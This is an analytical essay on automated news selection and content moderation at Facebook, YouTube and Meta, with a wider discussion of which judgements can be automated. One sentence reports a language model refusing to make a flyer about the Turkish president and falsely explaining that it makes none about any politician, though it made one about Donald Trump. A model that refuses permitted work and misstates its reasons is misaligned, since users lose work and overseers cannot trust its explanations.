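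A developer can narrow down the cause by giving the model a correct, up-to-date article and asking again. If the answer is now right, the search was probably at fault. If it is still wrong, the problem is in how the model reads or writes. The developer can then check whether the reward model scores the wrong answer above the right one, which would suggest that raters' preferences encouraged the error. The broadcasters graded only the finished answers, which measures how often readers get bad information but can't distinguish between these causes.

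Repeating a question also helps reveal errors. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes inconsistent answers from chatbots. If an answer changes when the facts haven't, readers have reason to doubt it even if they don't know the truth. Repeating the question doesn't help them spot a mistake that the model makes every time.

### True, new, important, and to whom

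News judgement combines several questions, and these systems handle some better than others. Chatbots are now good at judging whether a claim is true when it is well-known propaganda, as the NPR test shows. Such claims have often drawn published rebuttals that a chatbot can find. A new hoax, as the Kelly story was, may have none after an hour, so the test is weaker evidence that a chatbot would have stopped that story.

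Software can quickly detect new topics by counting posts across a whole platform, but a sudden rise in posts isn't necessarily news. "#lunch" surges every day, and people had to remove it from Facebook's Trending lists. Missing important news was a more serious error. In 2014, police and protesters clashed in Ferguson, Missouri, after an officer shot the teenager Michael Brown. *Why Getting Rid of Human Editors Won't Solve Facebook's Bias Problem* (Ingram, 2016) reports that most users' Trending lists showed the "Ice Bucket" charity challenge instead of the clashes. Ingram couldn't tell why, but Facebook later disclosed that its algorithm at the time had failed to pick up topics that stayed at a very high volume, and that reviewers had added Ferguson by hand to compensate. An algorithm that looks only at growth will pick a subject that goes from 1,000 posts an hour to 5,000 over one that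 holds steady at 100,000.

The evidence is weakest on judging whether a story *matters*, because none of these systems had to do so directly. Trending counted posts and, for a time, relied on the judgement of ten newsrooms, while Twitter's feed predicted reactions. After the curators left, Trending featured an obscene video involving a McDonald's sandwich. Facebook responded that any trending topic that reflected a real event could appear, according to Associated Press' *Facebook changes to Trending Topics questioned after blunder* (2016). The video was real, recent and popular, so it met all the company's written criteria. People also disagree about what matters because their values differ, and a better count of posts would not settle the disagreement.

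Software can judge *to whom* a story matters more easily when the question is one of taste, because it can learn that one reader follows football and another follows opera. Across all subjects, people in the Twitter audit slightly preferred the personalised tweets. For politics, they preferred the newest tweets from accounts they followed, which can be selected without any prediction.

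## What automated content moderation shows

Facebook's owner, Meta, says the software that removes posts from Facebook depends on human decisions. A single wrong decision can lead one of Meta's tools to remove every copy of a picture. Nobody has shown, however, that Facebook's Trending algorithm learned from its curators.

### The cartoon in the bank

In September 2020, during protests in Colombia over a police killing, a Facebook user there posted a cartoon as a comment. It imitated the national police crest but showed three officers beating someone on the ground, with a Spanish caption meaning "Baton and Kick". Facebook's software removed the comment 16 months later, in January 2022, although it had only three views and nobody had reported it.

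The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) traces the cartoon's removal to a *Media Matching Service bank*, a store of images that reviewers have judged to break a particular rule. The software converts each banked image into a string of data called a *hash* and compares it with the hashes of other posts. When it finds a match, it can delete the copy, cover it with a warning or deliberately leave it alone. Some banks check only new uploads, while others also search old posts, so a comment from 2020 could be removed in 2022.

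A reviewer had put the cartoon in an image bank meant for criminal organisations. Meta told the Board that two reviewers must agree before an image is added, so presumably a second person made the same mistake. When the user appealed, Meta upheld the removal but cited a different rule, the one against inciting violence. It later accepted that the cartoon broke neither rule.

Users appealed against 215 removals of this cartoon and won 210 times. The user whose case reached the Board was one of the five who lost. Despite the successful appeals, the cartoon stayed in the bank until the Board took up the case, about a month after Meta removed that user's comment. Meta then restored the other copies too, but barred the Board from publishing how many there were.

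Matching against a bank repeats a person's decision about a picture, including any mistake, on identical or nearly identical copies, but it can't classify new pictures. The classifiers in earlier examples learn from thousands of decisions at once, so they can flag new pictures, and any single mistaken decision has little influence on them.

Suppose each reviewer mistakes one harmless image in 50 for a violation, and these mistakes are unrelated. Two reviewers will both be wrong about one image in 2,500. After they have looked at a million harmless images, the bank will wrongly contain 400 of them, and the software will remove every copy. In a classifier's training data, 400 scattered mistakes among a million labels would make almost no difference, because training averages out random errors. But if the mistakes had something in common, such as most of them being drawings of police officers,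 the classifier might learn to flag new drawings of police officers, which matching would leave alone.

### Appeals that never reached the source

Correcting a classifier usually takes new labels and more training. A wrong bank entry should be easier to fix, because deleting it stops the removals it causes. But each successful appeal over the cartoon restored one copy and left the entry in place, so the software kept removing others.

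Meta already had enough information to find the mistake. If the entry had been correct, and the people who handle appeals wrongly reversed one correct removal in five, the first ten appeals would all succeed only about once in ten million times, assuming their mistakes were unrelated. The removals and successful appeals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers around the time Meta removed the user's comment. A month later, nobody had reviewed the entry, and the Board could not establish whether the engineers had told the teams responsible for reviewing it.

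Meta said in its reply, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* (2023), that more of its teams would adopt an "appeals circuit breaker". This pauses enforcement against an image after a small number of successful appeals, if they make up a reasonable share of all appeals, so that someone can review the image again. Teams can also move a harmless image to an "ignore" bank, which protects later copies from enforcement.

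The Board asked Meta to publish its banks' error rates for each type of rule, but Meta declined. It argued that such figures could confuse people because a later step may correct an earlier error. In the cartoon case, the later step corrected the error only for users who appealed and won.

### Fewer moderators, more software

The pandemic gave an unplanned test of what happens when a platform suddenly has fewer reviewers. In March 2020, YouTube and Facebook sent many of their moderators home and let software make more decisions without them. YouTube's transparency figures for the quarters before and after the change are roughly these:

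| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos restored after an appeal | 41,000 | 160,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 49% |

Users appealed against a little under 3% of removals in both quarters, but their success rate doubled. This suggests that a larger share of the removals were wrong, though appeals can't show how many, since most people never appealed.

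Some of the extra mistakes came from a choice YouTube made, rather than from errors the software had learned from people. YouTube said it had to either leave up more harmful videos or remove more harmless ones, and it chose the second, as a platform does when it lowers a filter's threshold.

Facebook's removals for hate speech rose from 9.6 million to 22.5 million, partly because it had extended automatic detection to more languages. Its removals of posts about suicide and self-injury fell from 1.7 million to 911,000, because that work still needed people. Facebook couldn't always offer appeals during those months, so its count of successful appeals can't be compared with the previous count.

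In 2021, Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked documents that reportedly showed the company's terrorism detectors wrongly deleted non-violent Arabic content 77% of the time. This probably means that 77% of the Arabic posts they removed were harmless, not that they removed 77% of all harmless Arabic posts.

A detector can reach that figure even if it is right about nearly every harmless post. Suppose 100 of 100,000 posts support terrorism. If the detector catches 90 of them and wrongly removes 0.3% of the rest, it removes about 390 posts, of which 300, or 77%, are harmless. When violations are rare, the share of harmless posts that a system leaves alone is weak evidence of how often its removals are right.

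### What the European figures reveal

The European Union's Digital Services Act obliges large platforms to publish moderation data. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) covers January to June 2025, before the company's latest AI systems took over much of the work. Software made 81% of the 23.8 million removals of ordinary posts and comments in the EU, but its share varied widely:

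| Reason for removal | Removals made by software | Posts restored per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 99% | 27 |
| Nudity and sexual activity | 94% | 55 |
| Cybersecurity | 91% | 94 |
| Dangerous individuals and organisations | 71% | 41 |
| Hateful conduct | 49% | 12 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15% | 17 |
| Violence and incitement | 11% | 16 |

(The last column is approximate, because some restored posts came from appeals in an earlier period.)

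Appeals succeeded more often in the categories where software did most of the moderation. Software may have made more mistakes there, but the figures don't separate its removals from people's. Mistakes about nudity may also be easier to recognise. A second reviewer can see at once that someone is wearing a swimsuit, but one who rereads an insult with the same guideline and no more context will probably agree with the first.

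Meta also publishes the share of automatic removals that it later reversed, by language. For Facebook posts and comments, the share was 10.7% in English, 15.7% in French, 18.5% in German, 20.6% in Spanish and 23.1% in Italian. Slovenian had the lowest rate, at 5.9%, and Maltese the highest, at 24.7%.

These rates measure how many removals were reversed, not how many were wrong. Meta notes that it restores some posts it had removed correctly and never restores some it had removed by mistake. A published rate of 10% could mean that 20% of removals in a language were wrong and users got half of those reversed, or that 40% were wrong and users got a quarter reversed. Slovenian's low rate could therefore reflect accurate software or users who seldom appeal. The rates do show that an average for all languages can hide large differences between them, and that widely spoken languages don't necessarily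 have lower rates than small ones.

According to the same report, reviewers mark which rule a post breaks, and their labels train the classifiers and add to the lists that the matching tools use. Before launching a new tool, Meta runs it without letting it act, and people judge the decisions it would have made. After launch, engineers watch for unusual numbers of appeals and reversals. This can reveal a sudden failure, but a steady error that users seldom challenge would look normal.

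### Meta's change in 2026

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would move much of this work to more advanced AI over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. It said the new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas its earlier tools covered about 80 languages. It said it would deploy a system only after it had consistently performed better than existing methods in tests. People would still make the most consequential decisions, including appeals against account bans.

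In Meta's early results, the new systems stopped 5,000 login-theft attempts a day that no review team had caught. They found twice as much sexual solicitation as reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and cut user reports about the most impersonated celebrities by over 80%. One system recognised a stolen account from a login in a new place, a changed password and an edited profile, none of which looks suspicious alone. These cases usually involve a fact to find, such as whether a shop is fake or an account stolen, so the results are weaker evidence of how well the systems judge satire or political insults.

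The heise online article *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report, says that language models had already replaced half of all requests for human review at Meta. For some kinds of content, the company planned to have AI handle nine in ten moderation tasks by the end of the year. Critics inside Meta said that it was moving too fast, that the models blocked harmless posts, and that it lacked adequate measures of their performance. Meta rejected these criticisms.

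*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes similar complaints that employees made to the Guardian in November 2026. They said the systems often miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and that users find it harder than before to get wrong decisions corrected. They also said some review teams are half their former size. One employee said they tried to report a problem to certain teams and found that those teams no longer existed.

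Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made, on average, "13 percent fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing against violating content" and found 10% more actual violations. It denied any political bias and pointed out that users can appeal.

The employees know how the work is going from the inside, but they are anonymous, and people whose colleagues have lost their jobs to a system may judge it harshly. They also tend to hear about the cases that went wrong. Meta has the data, but it also has an interest in the outcome, since the change could save it billions of dollars according to the Financial Times's informants. (Meta denies that saving money is the motive.)

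*Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that Repro Uncensored, a monitoring group, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. The monthly rate rose sixfold, but the group could count only the cases it learned of, and Meta announced the new systems only in March. Facebook closed 109 million accounts in the EU alone in the first half of 2025, mostly under its rules on account integrity, so an outside count of a few hundred cases can't show how often Facebook makes mistakes.

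*Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that users can often appeal a wrongful ban only through more AI, but Meta said in March that people would make the final decision on such appeals. Both claims could be true if users have to get past an automated assistant before a person looks at their case.

### What the Oversight Board hopes and fears

The Board has seen potential benefits in the change, despite its criticism over the cartoon. Its four co-chairs (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues) responded to the March announcement in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. They thought the new systems could wrongly remove fewer posts, explain decisions better, improve moderation in languages that platforms have neglected, and spare reviewers from some of the most disturbing material.

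The co-chairs warned that AI still handles sarcasm, humour and coded language poorly, and that it may fail to keep up when a crisis breaks out. They also worried about language models effectively determining what people may say without human rights at the centre. To address these concerns, they asked Meta to publish its test results, including how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones. They argued that independent oversight is necessary whether people or machines do the moderating.

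In October the Oversight Board invited public comments for a study of content moderation by language models. The study will draw on early, confidential access to Meta's new system, according to the Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). The Board has not yet published its findings.

### What Meta counts as a mistake

Both sides of the dispute could be right, because a system can make fewer mistakes on average and still get worse for some users. Suppose that 90% of the posts in a test are in English, and that people make the wrong decision on 10% of posts in every language:

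| | Share of test posts | People's error rate | AI's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 10% | 8% |
| Other languages | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| All posts | 100% | 10% | 8.7% |

In an invented example, the AI makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but 50% more in languages other than English. Meta's statement didn't specify which languages or types of post the test covered, how many decisions it compared or how often the human reviewers were wrong.

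It also matters whether "13 percent fewer" refers to the number of wrongful removals or the error rate. If human moderators remove 1,000 posts and 10% of those removals are wrong, they make 100 mistakes. If an AI has a 13% lower error rate, 8.7%, but removes 2,000 posts, it makes 174 mistakes, which is 74% more, even though each of its removals is more likely to be correct.

Mistakes can also fall without any improvement in judgement. In 2025 Meta said it had roughly halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025) notes that the company didn't explain how it got this figure. Over the same period, Facebook's spam removals fell from 730 million to 366 million. A company that makes half as many removals will make about half as many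 wrong ones if its judgement stays the same.

Every count of mistakes also needs a reference answer. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says that the company compares a system's decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers" before using the system. These reviewers are a sensible choice because they know the rules well, but their answers are still human judgements and can be wrong. According to heise online, Meta trained its language models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals. If experienced reviewers made those decisions too, a model could learn their habits and score higher than ordinary reviewers on the test, even on posts that the experienced reviewers get wrong.

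The original reviewers got the cartoon wrong, but those who handled the appeals nearly always got it right. A test with new reviewers would therefore probably have exposed the mistake. Such a test would be less likely to expose a mistake that most reviewers share, such as misreading African American English.

### Is moderation getting more accurate?

Readers can also check the company's claim against Meta's regular reports. Since late 2025 these have included *precision*, the share of removals that were correct. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that people label a sample of removed posts, sometimes with two people per post and a third to settle disagreements, and that these labellers make mistakes too.

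Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was wrong. For the first half of 2026, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives averages of about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram. Facebook's precision barely changed, while Instagram's share of wrong removals may have fallen from nearly 13% to about 8%. The new systems are therefore unlikely to have caused a general collapse in accuracy, at least as Meta measures it. The figures don't show what the AI contributed, because they combine its removals with those made by people and older software.

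Overall precision figures are also a poor guide to how well platforms moderate political speech. Facebook removes hundreds of millions of posts for spam in a quarter and fewer than ten million for violence and incitement. Suppose it removes 300 million spam posts with 92% precision and 10 million violent ones with 60% precision. The combined precision is 91%, so the 40% error rate on violent posts lowers the figure by only one point. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) warns against applying precision for spam to violence and incitement. Meta measures precision separately for different types of violation, wherever it has enough samples, to estimate its total number of wrong removals, so it already has at least some of the breakdown that critics want.

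Precision doesn't count violations that a platform misses. To account for these, Meta estimates *prevalence*, roughly the share of what people see that breaks a rule. In its latest report, Meta says the prevalence of nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% between the end of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, and credits language models with closing gaps in enforcement. This is evidence in Meta's favour, but the estimates also depend on how people label the samples. In the third quarter of 2025, the measured prevalence of nudity and violence rose on both platforms, largely, Meta said, because it had changed how it trained reviewers and organised their work.

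In March, Meta said in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it was also using AI to help measure prevalence, and that its next reports would reflect this. If the measuring system resembles the one that removes posts, it may miss the same violations. Suppose there are 1,000 nude pictures, the removal system takes down 800, and the measuring system recognises only 20 of the remaining 200. Measured prevalence would then be a tenth of the real figure. Meta hasn't said how similar the two systems are, so it isn't known whether this happens.

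Two studies by outside researchers tested language models on moderation tasks, but neither tested Meta's system. Majumdar and colleagues compared models with Bluesky's whole moderation operation rather than with a person reading the same posts. The study of sexism detection in Arabic gives some support to the complaint about languages other than English, since a leading model tended to flag too much.

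### Where the wrong decisions come from

The cartoon is the clearest example of software inheriting an error from annotators. People misjudged it, and the software repeated their judgement exactly. The dialect studies show the same problem in classifiers. Better or more varied annotators would have prevented both errors.

Written rules cause a different kind of failure, because a reviewer or a model can follow a bad rule correctly. Facebook's rules in 2022 banned "praise, substantive support and representation" of dangerous organisations. A model that applied "representation" too literally could remove a cartoon that mocks a gang. If the rule really required that, better annotators wouldn't help, and someone would have to rewrite the rule. Software can also keep enforcing old rules after a company has changed them. In 2025 Meta was reviewing its banned accounts partly to make sure it wasn't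 still enforcing policies that no longer existed.

Some of the errors that people describe as a lack of nuance come from missing context, such as the earlier comment that made "Keep the hell out" harmless. The remedy is to give the model that comment. Software can also have more context than a person. In the case of the stolen account, it connected three changes that a reviewer might have dismissed one by one.

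Other errors come from how a company runs its systems. YouTube chose to accept more wrong removals in 2020, and an unspecified bug more than doubled wrong removals at Meta for a short time in late 2025. The cartoon is another example, because an alert that somebody acted on would have limited the damage from the reviewers' mistake. With fewer people left to act on alerts, such failures could become more common even if the AI's decisions improve.

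The public evidence doesn't show which of these causes produced the errors that Meta's employees describe. Any of them could produce an outcome that looks like political bias. The Oversight Board had the same difficulty in its separate study of political speech.

A company could find the cause of disputed removals by giving a sample of them to people who know the language and the place. They would first judge each post as the original reviewer or model saw it, then again with the whole conversation. If they disagree with the removal on the first reading, the fault is probably in the labels or the model. If they change their minds after seeing the whole conversation, context was missing. If they agree that the rule requires removal but think the post should stay up, the problem is the rule.

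### What Meta could publish

Meta could settle much of the dispute by publishing one comparison of its AI and its ordinary reviewers. Both would decide the same random sample of posts, including posts that nobody had flagged. An outside panel that included speakers of each language would set the reference answers without knowing the AI's or the reviewers' decisions. Meta would then report wrong removals and missed violations separately for each language and type of rule, along with the number of posts in each group. Where panel members disagreed, it would report the split instead of a single answer.

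A few hundred removals would usually be enough to detect a serious failure. If 10% of human moderators' removals in some language are wrong, and 20% of the AI's are, a sample of about 200 removals from each would be enough to detect the difference four times out of five, by the usual statistical standard. Confirming an improvement from 10% to 8.7%, or 13% fewer mistakes, would take about 8,000 from each. A company that can reliably measure a 13% average improvement should therefore have little trouble checking whether its system has doubled the error rate in Arabic or Spanish.

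The results would also need a date and the name of the model. The Financial Times had reported the same 13% and 10% figures months before Meta's November statement. It also reported that Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and had told employees to switch to Meta's own model, Muse Spark. It is therefore unclear which model the "latest tests" describe.

Meta could also learn from its existing European data. The reversal rates for early 2025 give a baseline for 24 languages, and rates for 2026 would show where they have risen or fallen. To interpret the changes, readers would need to know how many people appealed in each language and whether a person or an AI decided those appeals. A reversal rate could fall simply because an AI was upholding its own earlier decisions.

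The Oversight Board may be able to answer some of these questions in its forthcoming report, since it has seen the new system at work. How much the Board can reveal will depend partly on Meta, which stopped it from publishing even the number of cartoons removed.

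## Which judgements remain hard to automate, and when a system can be relied on

Some critics would object to letting Meta's AI decide even if Meta published such a comparison and the AI made fewer mistakes than its reviewers in every language. They think judgement involves more than choosing the right label.

### The case that judgement is more than prediction

In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning people's own words into questions. He was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with it. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he argued that computers shouldn't do the work of judges or psychiatrists. They might sometimes reach correct decisions, but only "on bases no human being should be willing to accept" (quoted in *The Limits of Computation*). According to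 Just Tech's summary of the book, his argument rests on a distinction between deciding, which is a calculation that can be programmed, and choosing, which takes judgement and so includes things like emotion that nobody can put into numbers.

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith made a similar distinction in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He called what computers do *reckoning* and reserved *judgment* for "dispassionate deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". On this view, a system that judges must care whether it has got the world right. In *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell agrees that no approach to AI has begun to deal with this.

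Social media companies say they need automated moderation because they have too many posts for people to review. In *Content moderation, AI, and the question of scale* (2020), Tarleton Gillespie, who studies social media, argues that even if companies could automate moderation effectively, it isn't clear that they should. An earlier essay by Gillespie in Logic (2018) argues that platforms of this size differ in kind from smaller ones. The moderator of a chess club's forum can discuss a deleted joke with the members, but a platform with billions of users applies the same rule to groups that have never met.

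These arguments contain three practical claims: that new cases can require people to revise their standards, that people affected by a decision deserve to be given reasons for it, and that someone must be accountable for the decision. Each claim can be true without the others, and recent AI systems affect each one differently.

### New cases

Residents of a flooded town might post jokes about their new swimming pools on a platform that bans mocking disaster victims. Whoever wrote that rule was thinking of mockery by outsiders.

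A classifier trained on old labels could easily get this wrong. In an interview, *Considering the Human Rights Impacts of LLM Content Moderation* (Hendrix, 2025), Marlena Wisniak, a lawyer who wrote a report on moderation by language models for the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, says that training data represent protests, conflicts and crises poorly because such events are exceptional by definition.

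A language model that works from a written policy has a better chance of recognising that the jokers are the victims and leaving their posts up. But making that exception in effect changes the rule.

Keydar, Mor and colleagues (2026), in *Bending the Rules*, explain the difficulty using the legal distinction between rules and standards. A rule, such as a 50 mph speed limit, settles in advance what people may do. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, leaves most of the decision to whoever applies it. Facebook's written policy on hate speech became more rule-like over the years, at least until 2025. Keydar and colleagues argue that language models nevertheless enforce it more like a standard, by drawing vast numbers of fine distinctions between cases. They call these distinctions "rules by the millions" and warn that such rules escape ordinary oversight.

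A model can extend a policy to a case its writers never imagined without anyone approving the extension or perhaps even knowing about it. If it leaves up the residents' jokes but deletes the same joke by a resident's sister in the next town, the platform is in effect applying a rule about residents' relatives that no one wrote. Policy staff might have drawn the line in the same place, but they could have debated it first and published the result. A platform can recover some of that scrutiny and openness by having the model report cases the policy doesn't clearly cover to people who can amend it.

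### Reasons

The philosopher James Moor answered Weizenbaum in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (Moor, 1979). He thought a computer's competence should be tested, and that the right test depends on the decision. Someone who regularly picks winning horses doesn't need to explain how. But nobody can count how many "correct" grades a professor has given, so students and colleagues have to look at the reasons for individual grades.

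Computers could already supply reasons of this kind. Moor's example was MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on treating bacterial infections. It had more than 200 rules of the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this", and could show a doctor which ones had led to its advice. In an early evaluation, experts found 75% of its recommended treatments acceptable. Moor also rejected Weizenbaum's claim that a computer must be an outsider to human concerns, arguing that a visiting doctor is an outsider too but may treat an infection better than anyone in the community.

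MYCIN explained its decisions by listing the rules it had actually used. Today's language models explain themselves far more fluently, but their explanations are less dependable in this respect. A language model generates an explanation the same way it generates any other text, and the explanation may not match whatever produced the decision. For example, the model's explanation for refusing to make a flyer about the Turkish president was that it made none about any politician, but it did make one about Donald Trump.

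A platform can test a model's stated reason for a decision by changing the fact it's based on. For example, if the stated reason for removing a post is that it names a private individual, the platform can run the same post through the model without the name. If the model still removes the post, the name wasn't the whole reason.

The reasons people give for their decisions also need testing. *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a law-review essay, remarks that judges who treat defendants of colour more harshly probably wouldn't want to admit that race affects their carefully considered decisions. Written reasons are still useful, because a higher court can reject a bad argument without knowing how the judge actually reached the decision. A model's reasons can be useful in the same way, provided someone reads them and can reverse the decision.

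### Someone to answer for it

Weizenbaum worried in 1972 that once no human is responsible for "what the machine says", nobody has a basis for challenging it. Better models don't remove this problem. Moor, who was much more open to computer decisions, agreed that a computer can cause harm but can't be sued. The people who use it therefore have to keep asking how competent it is and what evidence shows this.

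Language models can make it harder to find out who is responsible for a decision. As Wisniak points out in Hendrix's interview, a platform may run its moderation on another company's model, and neither company may be able to explain a particular decision. A user who wants a post restored may not know which company to approach. The law could hold the platform responsible for every removal, whatever software it used. Employing people isn't enough by itself, since Meta's engineers received an alert about the Colombian cartoon and the wrong entry still stayed in the bank.

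Moor would bar computers only from deciding what our basic goals and values should be and how to rank them. People use those goals to judge whether a computer is doing well, so a computer that could change them would be choosing the standards by which it is judged.

### People are inconsistent too

Few human decisions meet Smith's definition of judgement. A moderator who reviews 600 posts in an eight-hour shift has 48 seconds for each, and may not care much by the five-hundredth. According to The Monkey Cage (2018), platforms face a choice between software, which can handle large numbers of posts but is poor at context and subtle distinctions, and people, who can be subtler but need much more time to judge well and are prone to error, bias and inconsistency.

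Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein collected evidence of this inconsistency in their 2021 book *Noise*. They use *noise* to mean unwanted variation between judgements of the same case, including both random errors and the settled habits of individual judges. In a summary of the book, Sibony and Sunstein cite a study of criminal judges in which the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years.

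strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* reports that 828 executives in various industries were asked how much they expected expert judgements to vary, and their median answer was 10%. When underwriters at an insurance company priced identical policies, the median difference was 55%. For two quotes averaging $10,000, that means one of $7,250 and one of $12,750. The company's claims adjusters differed by 43%. Kahneman told Hidden Brain, in *Our Noisy Minds*, that the underwriters' figure set off the work that led to the book *Noise*.

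The book separates three sources of noise. Some judges are harsher than others in general. A judge may be harsher on a bad day. And two judges who are equally harsh on average may rank cases differently, because one is tough on burglars and the other on repeat offenders. Sibony and Sunstein say this last source is often the largest.

Noise adds to error in the same way as a shared lean does:

average squared error = (shared lean)² + (noise)²

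Suppose moderators score posts for severity from 0 to 10. Their scores average one point too high and typically scatter by two points around that average, so their mean squared error is 1² + 2² = 5. A model that copies this bias without the scatter has an error of 1. But an equally consistent model trained on labels from people who score three points too high on average has an error of 9, so the moderators are the better choice despite their inconsistency.

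Critics of the book *Noise*, by Kahneman et al., accept that people are inconsistent but dispute the book's conclusions. *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence* objects that defining noise as "unwanted" variation doesn't establish which variation is unwanted. If some judges are lenient and others average, it is unclear why the lenient ones should count as the problem. The essay also disputes that AI is free of noise in the way simple written formulas are. A machine-learning model derives its rules from examples, so two models trained on different samples of the same labels can classify the same post differently. A chatbot that picks its words partly at random can give conflicting answers to the same question. In *Gaurav Sood's review of the book Noise by Kahneman et al*, the statistician Andrew Gelman is convinced by Sood's argument that the subject is important but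 the book's recommendations rest on a selective and uncritical reading of often weak studies.

Despite these criticisms, a platform deciding whether to automate should still compare the model with the reviewers it actually has, in the time they actually get. It should also ask how well they would do under better working conditions. Sibony and Sunstein recommend averaging several independent judgements, or scoring the factors in a decision separately before combining them. A company can't justify automation by showing that software beats reviewers who get 48 seconds and no context, if those reviewers would beat the software given two minutes and the whole conversation.

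Accuracy alone may not settle whether a system should replace people. Sibony and Sunstein themselves accept that replacing them can violate an expectation of a fair hearing by a qualified human. That expectation is stronger for someone facing prison than for someone whose advertisement is filtered as spam.

### Four questions about a judgement

The arguments so far suggest four questions to ask before relying on a system. The first is whether its judgements can be checked independently, since such a check can expose mistakes that its trainers share. The second is whether informed people agree, since agreement suggests that there is a single answer to learn. The third is whether the training examples resemble the new case, which would make it more likely that the system has learned that answer. The fourth is whether someone deserves a reason for the judgement, because then a correct output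 isn't enough.

| Judgement | Is there an independent check? | Do informed people agree? | Do the examples cover the case? | Does anyone deserve a reason? | Reasonable division of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a formal proof | Yes, a proof checker | Yes | The checker doesn't need examples | Rarely, since the proof is the reason | Software checks the steps, and people check that the formal statement means what they intended |
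| Spotting known spam | Partly, a match with confirmed spam | Mostly | Yes | Briefly, if it blocks a sender | Software decides, and senders can appeal |
| Reading satire | No | Often, if they know the target | Often not, because the events are new | Yes, the author of a removed post | Software handles plain cases, and people who know the place decide the rest |
| Choosing a lead story | No | Often not | Only in part | Sometimes, the readers and the people in the news | Software finds candidates, and an editor chooses |
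| Setting a speech rule | No | No | No, the rule must also govern future cases | Yes, everyone the rule binds | People decide, and software tries out drafts on old posts |

The answers describe typical cases and can change. A model may easily recognise a picture mocking a president as satire after seeing a thousand similar ones, but struggle to do so the morning after a coup. A spam filter that starts blocking a charity's appeals is judging messages unlike its examples, even though its task is still called spam filtering.

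A model might do the job well even if the answer is "no". For example, it might choose lead stories that most readers prefer to the editor's. But the publisher would need to decide what counts as a good choice before anyone could test that, and making that decision is much of the editor's job.

### What is worth proving

The difference between checking whether a result is true and judging whether it matters is unusually clear in mathematics, where proof checkers can now settle whether many theorems are true. A checker will accept both a proof that 2 + 2 = 4, which is of no interest, and a proof of VP ≠ VNP, which took half a century to find, and its verdict does not show which result matters more.

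*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) addresses this gap. Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published the declaration on 11 September, a week after AI had solved one of the field's biggest open problems, according to *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026). The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems, but they object to companies using such problems as a benchmark, because a solution is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

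They write that solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the solution until a student could learn it from a textbook. If companies produce solutions faster than anyone can do this work, the number of solved problems no longer measures how much mathematicians understand. In machine-learning terms, a solved problem was a good label for progress as long as solving one required new understanding.

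More than 7,200 people had signed by 16 September, but some mathematicians disagreed. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) includes replies from Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, and M. Levent Doğan. Nguyen agrees that understanding gives mathematics its value, but argues that what counts as understanding has always changed. Mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully digested, and some human proofs run to thousands of pages that no one can fully absorb. Doğan points out that universities have long rewarded mathematicians for the number of papers they publish, so it would be odd to blame machines for producing results efficiently. He also asks why anyone should assume that AI will become superb at proving theorems but not at explaining them.

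Doğan's question weakens any claim that explanation will always need a person. But even if a machine could explain any theorem, mathematicians would still have to choose which explanations they want, because nobody has time for all of them. Nguyen counts this as a benefit, since a large number of machine proofs would force mathematicians to confront what is worth understanding. Tao had raised a similar issue in July at the International Congress of Mathematicians, where he called on the field to ask philosophical questions about its goals and values, according to Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026). Moor had listed the search for truth and understanding among the basic goals that computers shouldn't set. An AI could suggest promising questions, perhaps better ones than people would think of, but whether they are worth spending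 a career on depends on what mathematicians want from mathematics.

### When to pass a case to a person

A platform can divide most everyday decisions between software and people case by case. Computer scientists call it *deferral* when a system passes a case to a person because its estimated chance of error is too high. C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters, analysed the best threshold for doing this in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970).

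Let e be the system's estimated chance of being wrong. If an error costs 10 and a review costs 1, letting the system decide costs 10e on average. Passing the case to a person who always gets it right costs 1. Deferral is cheaper when

10e > 1, or e > 10%
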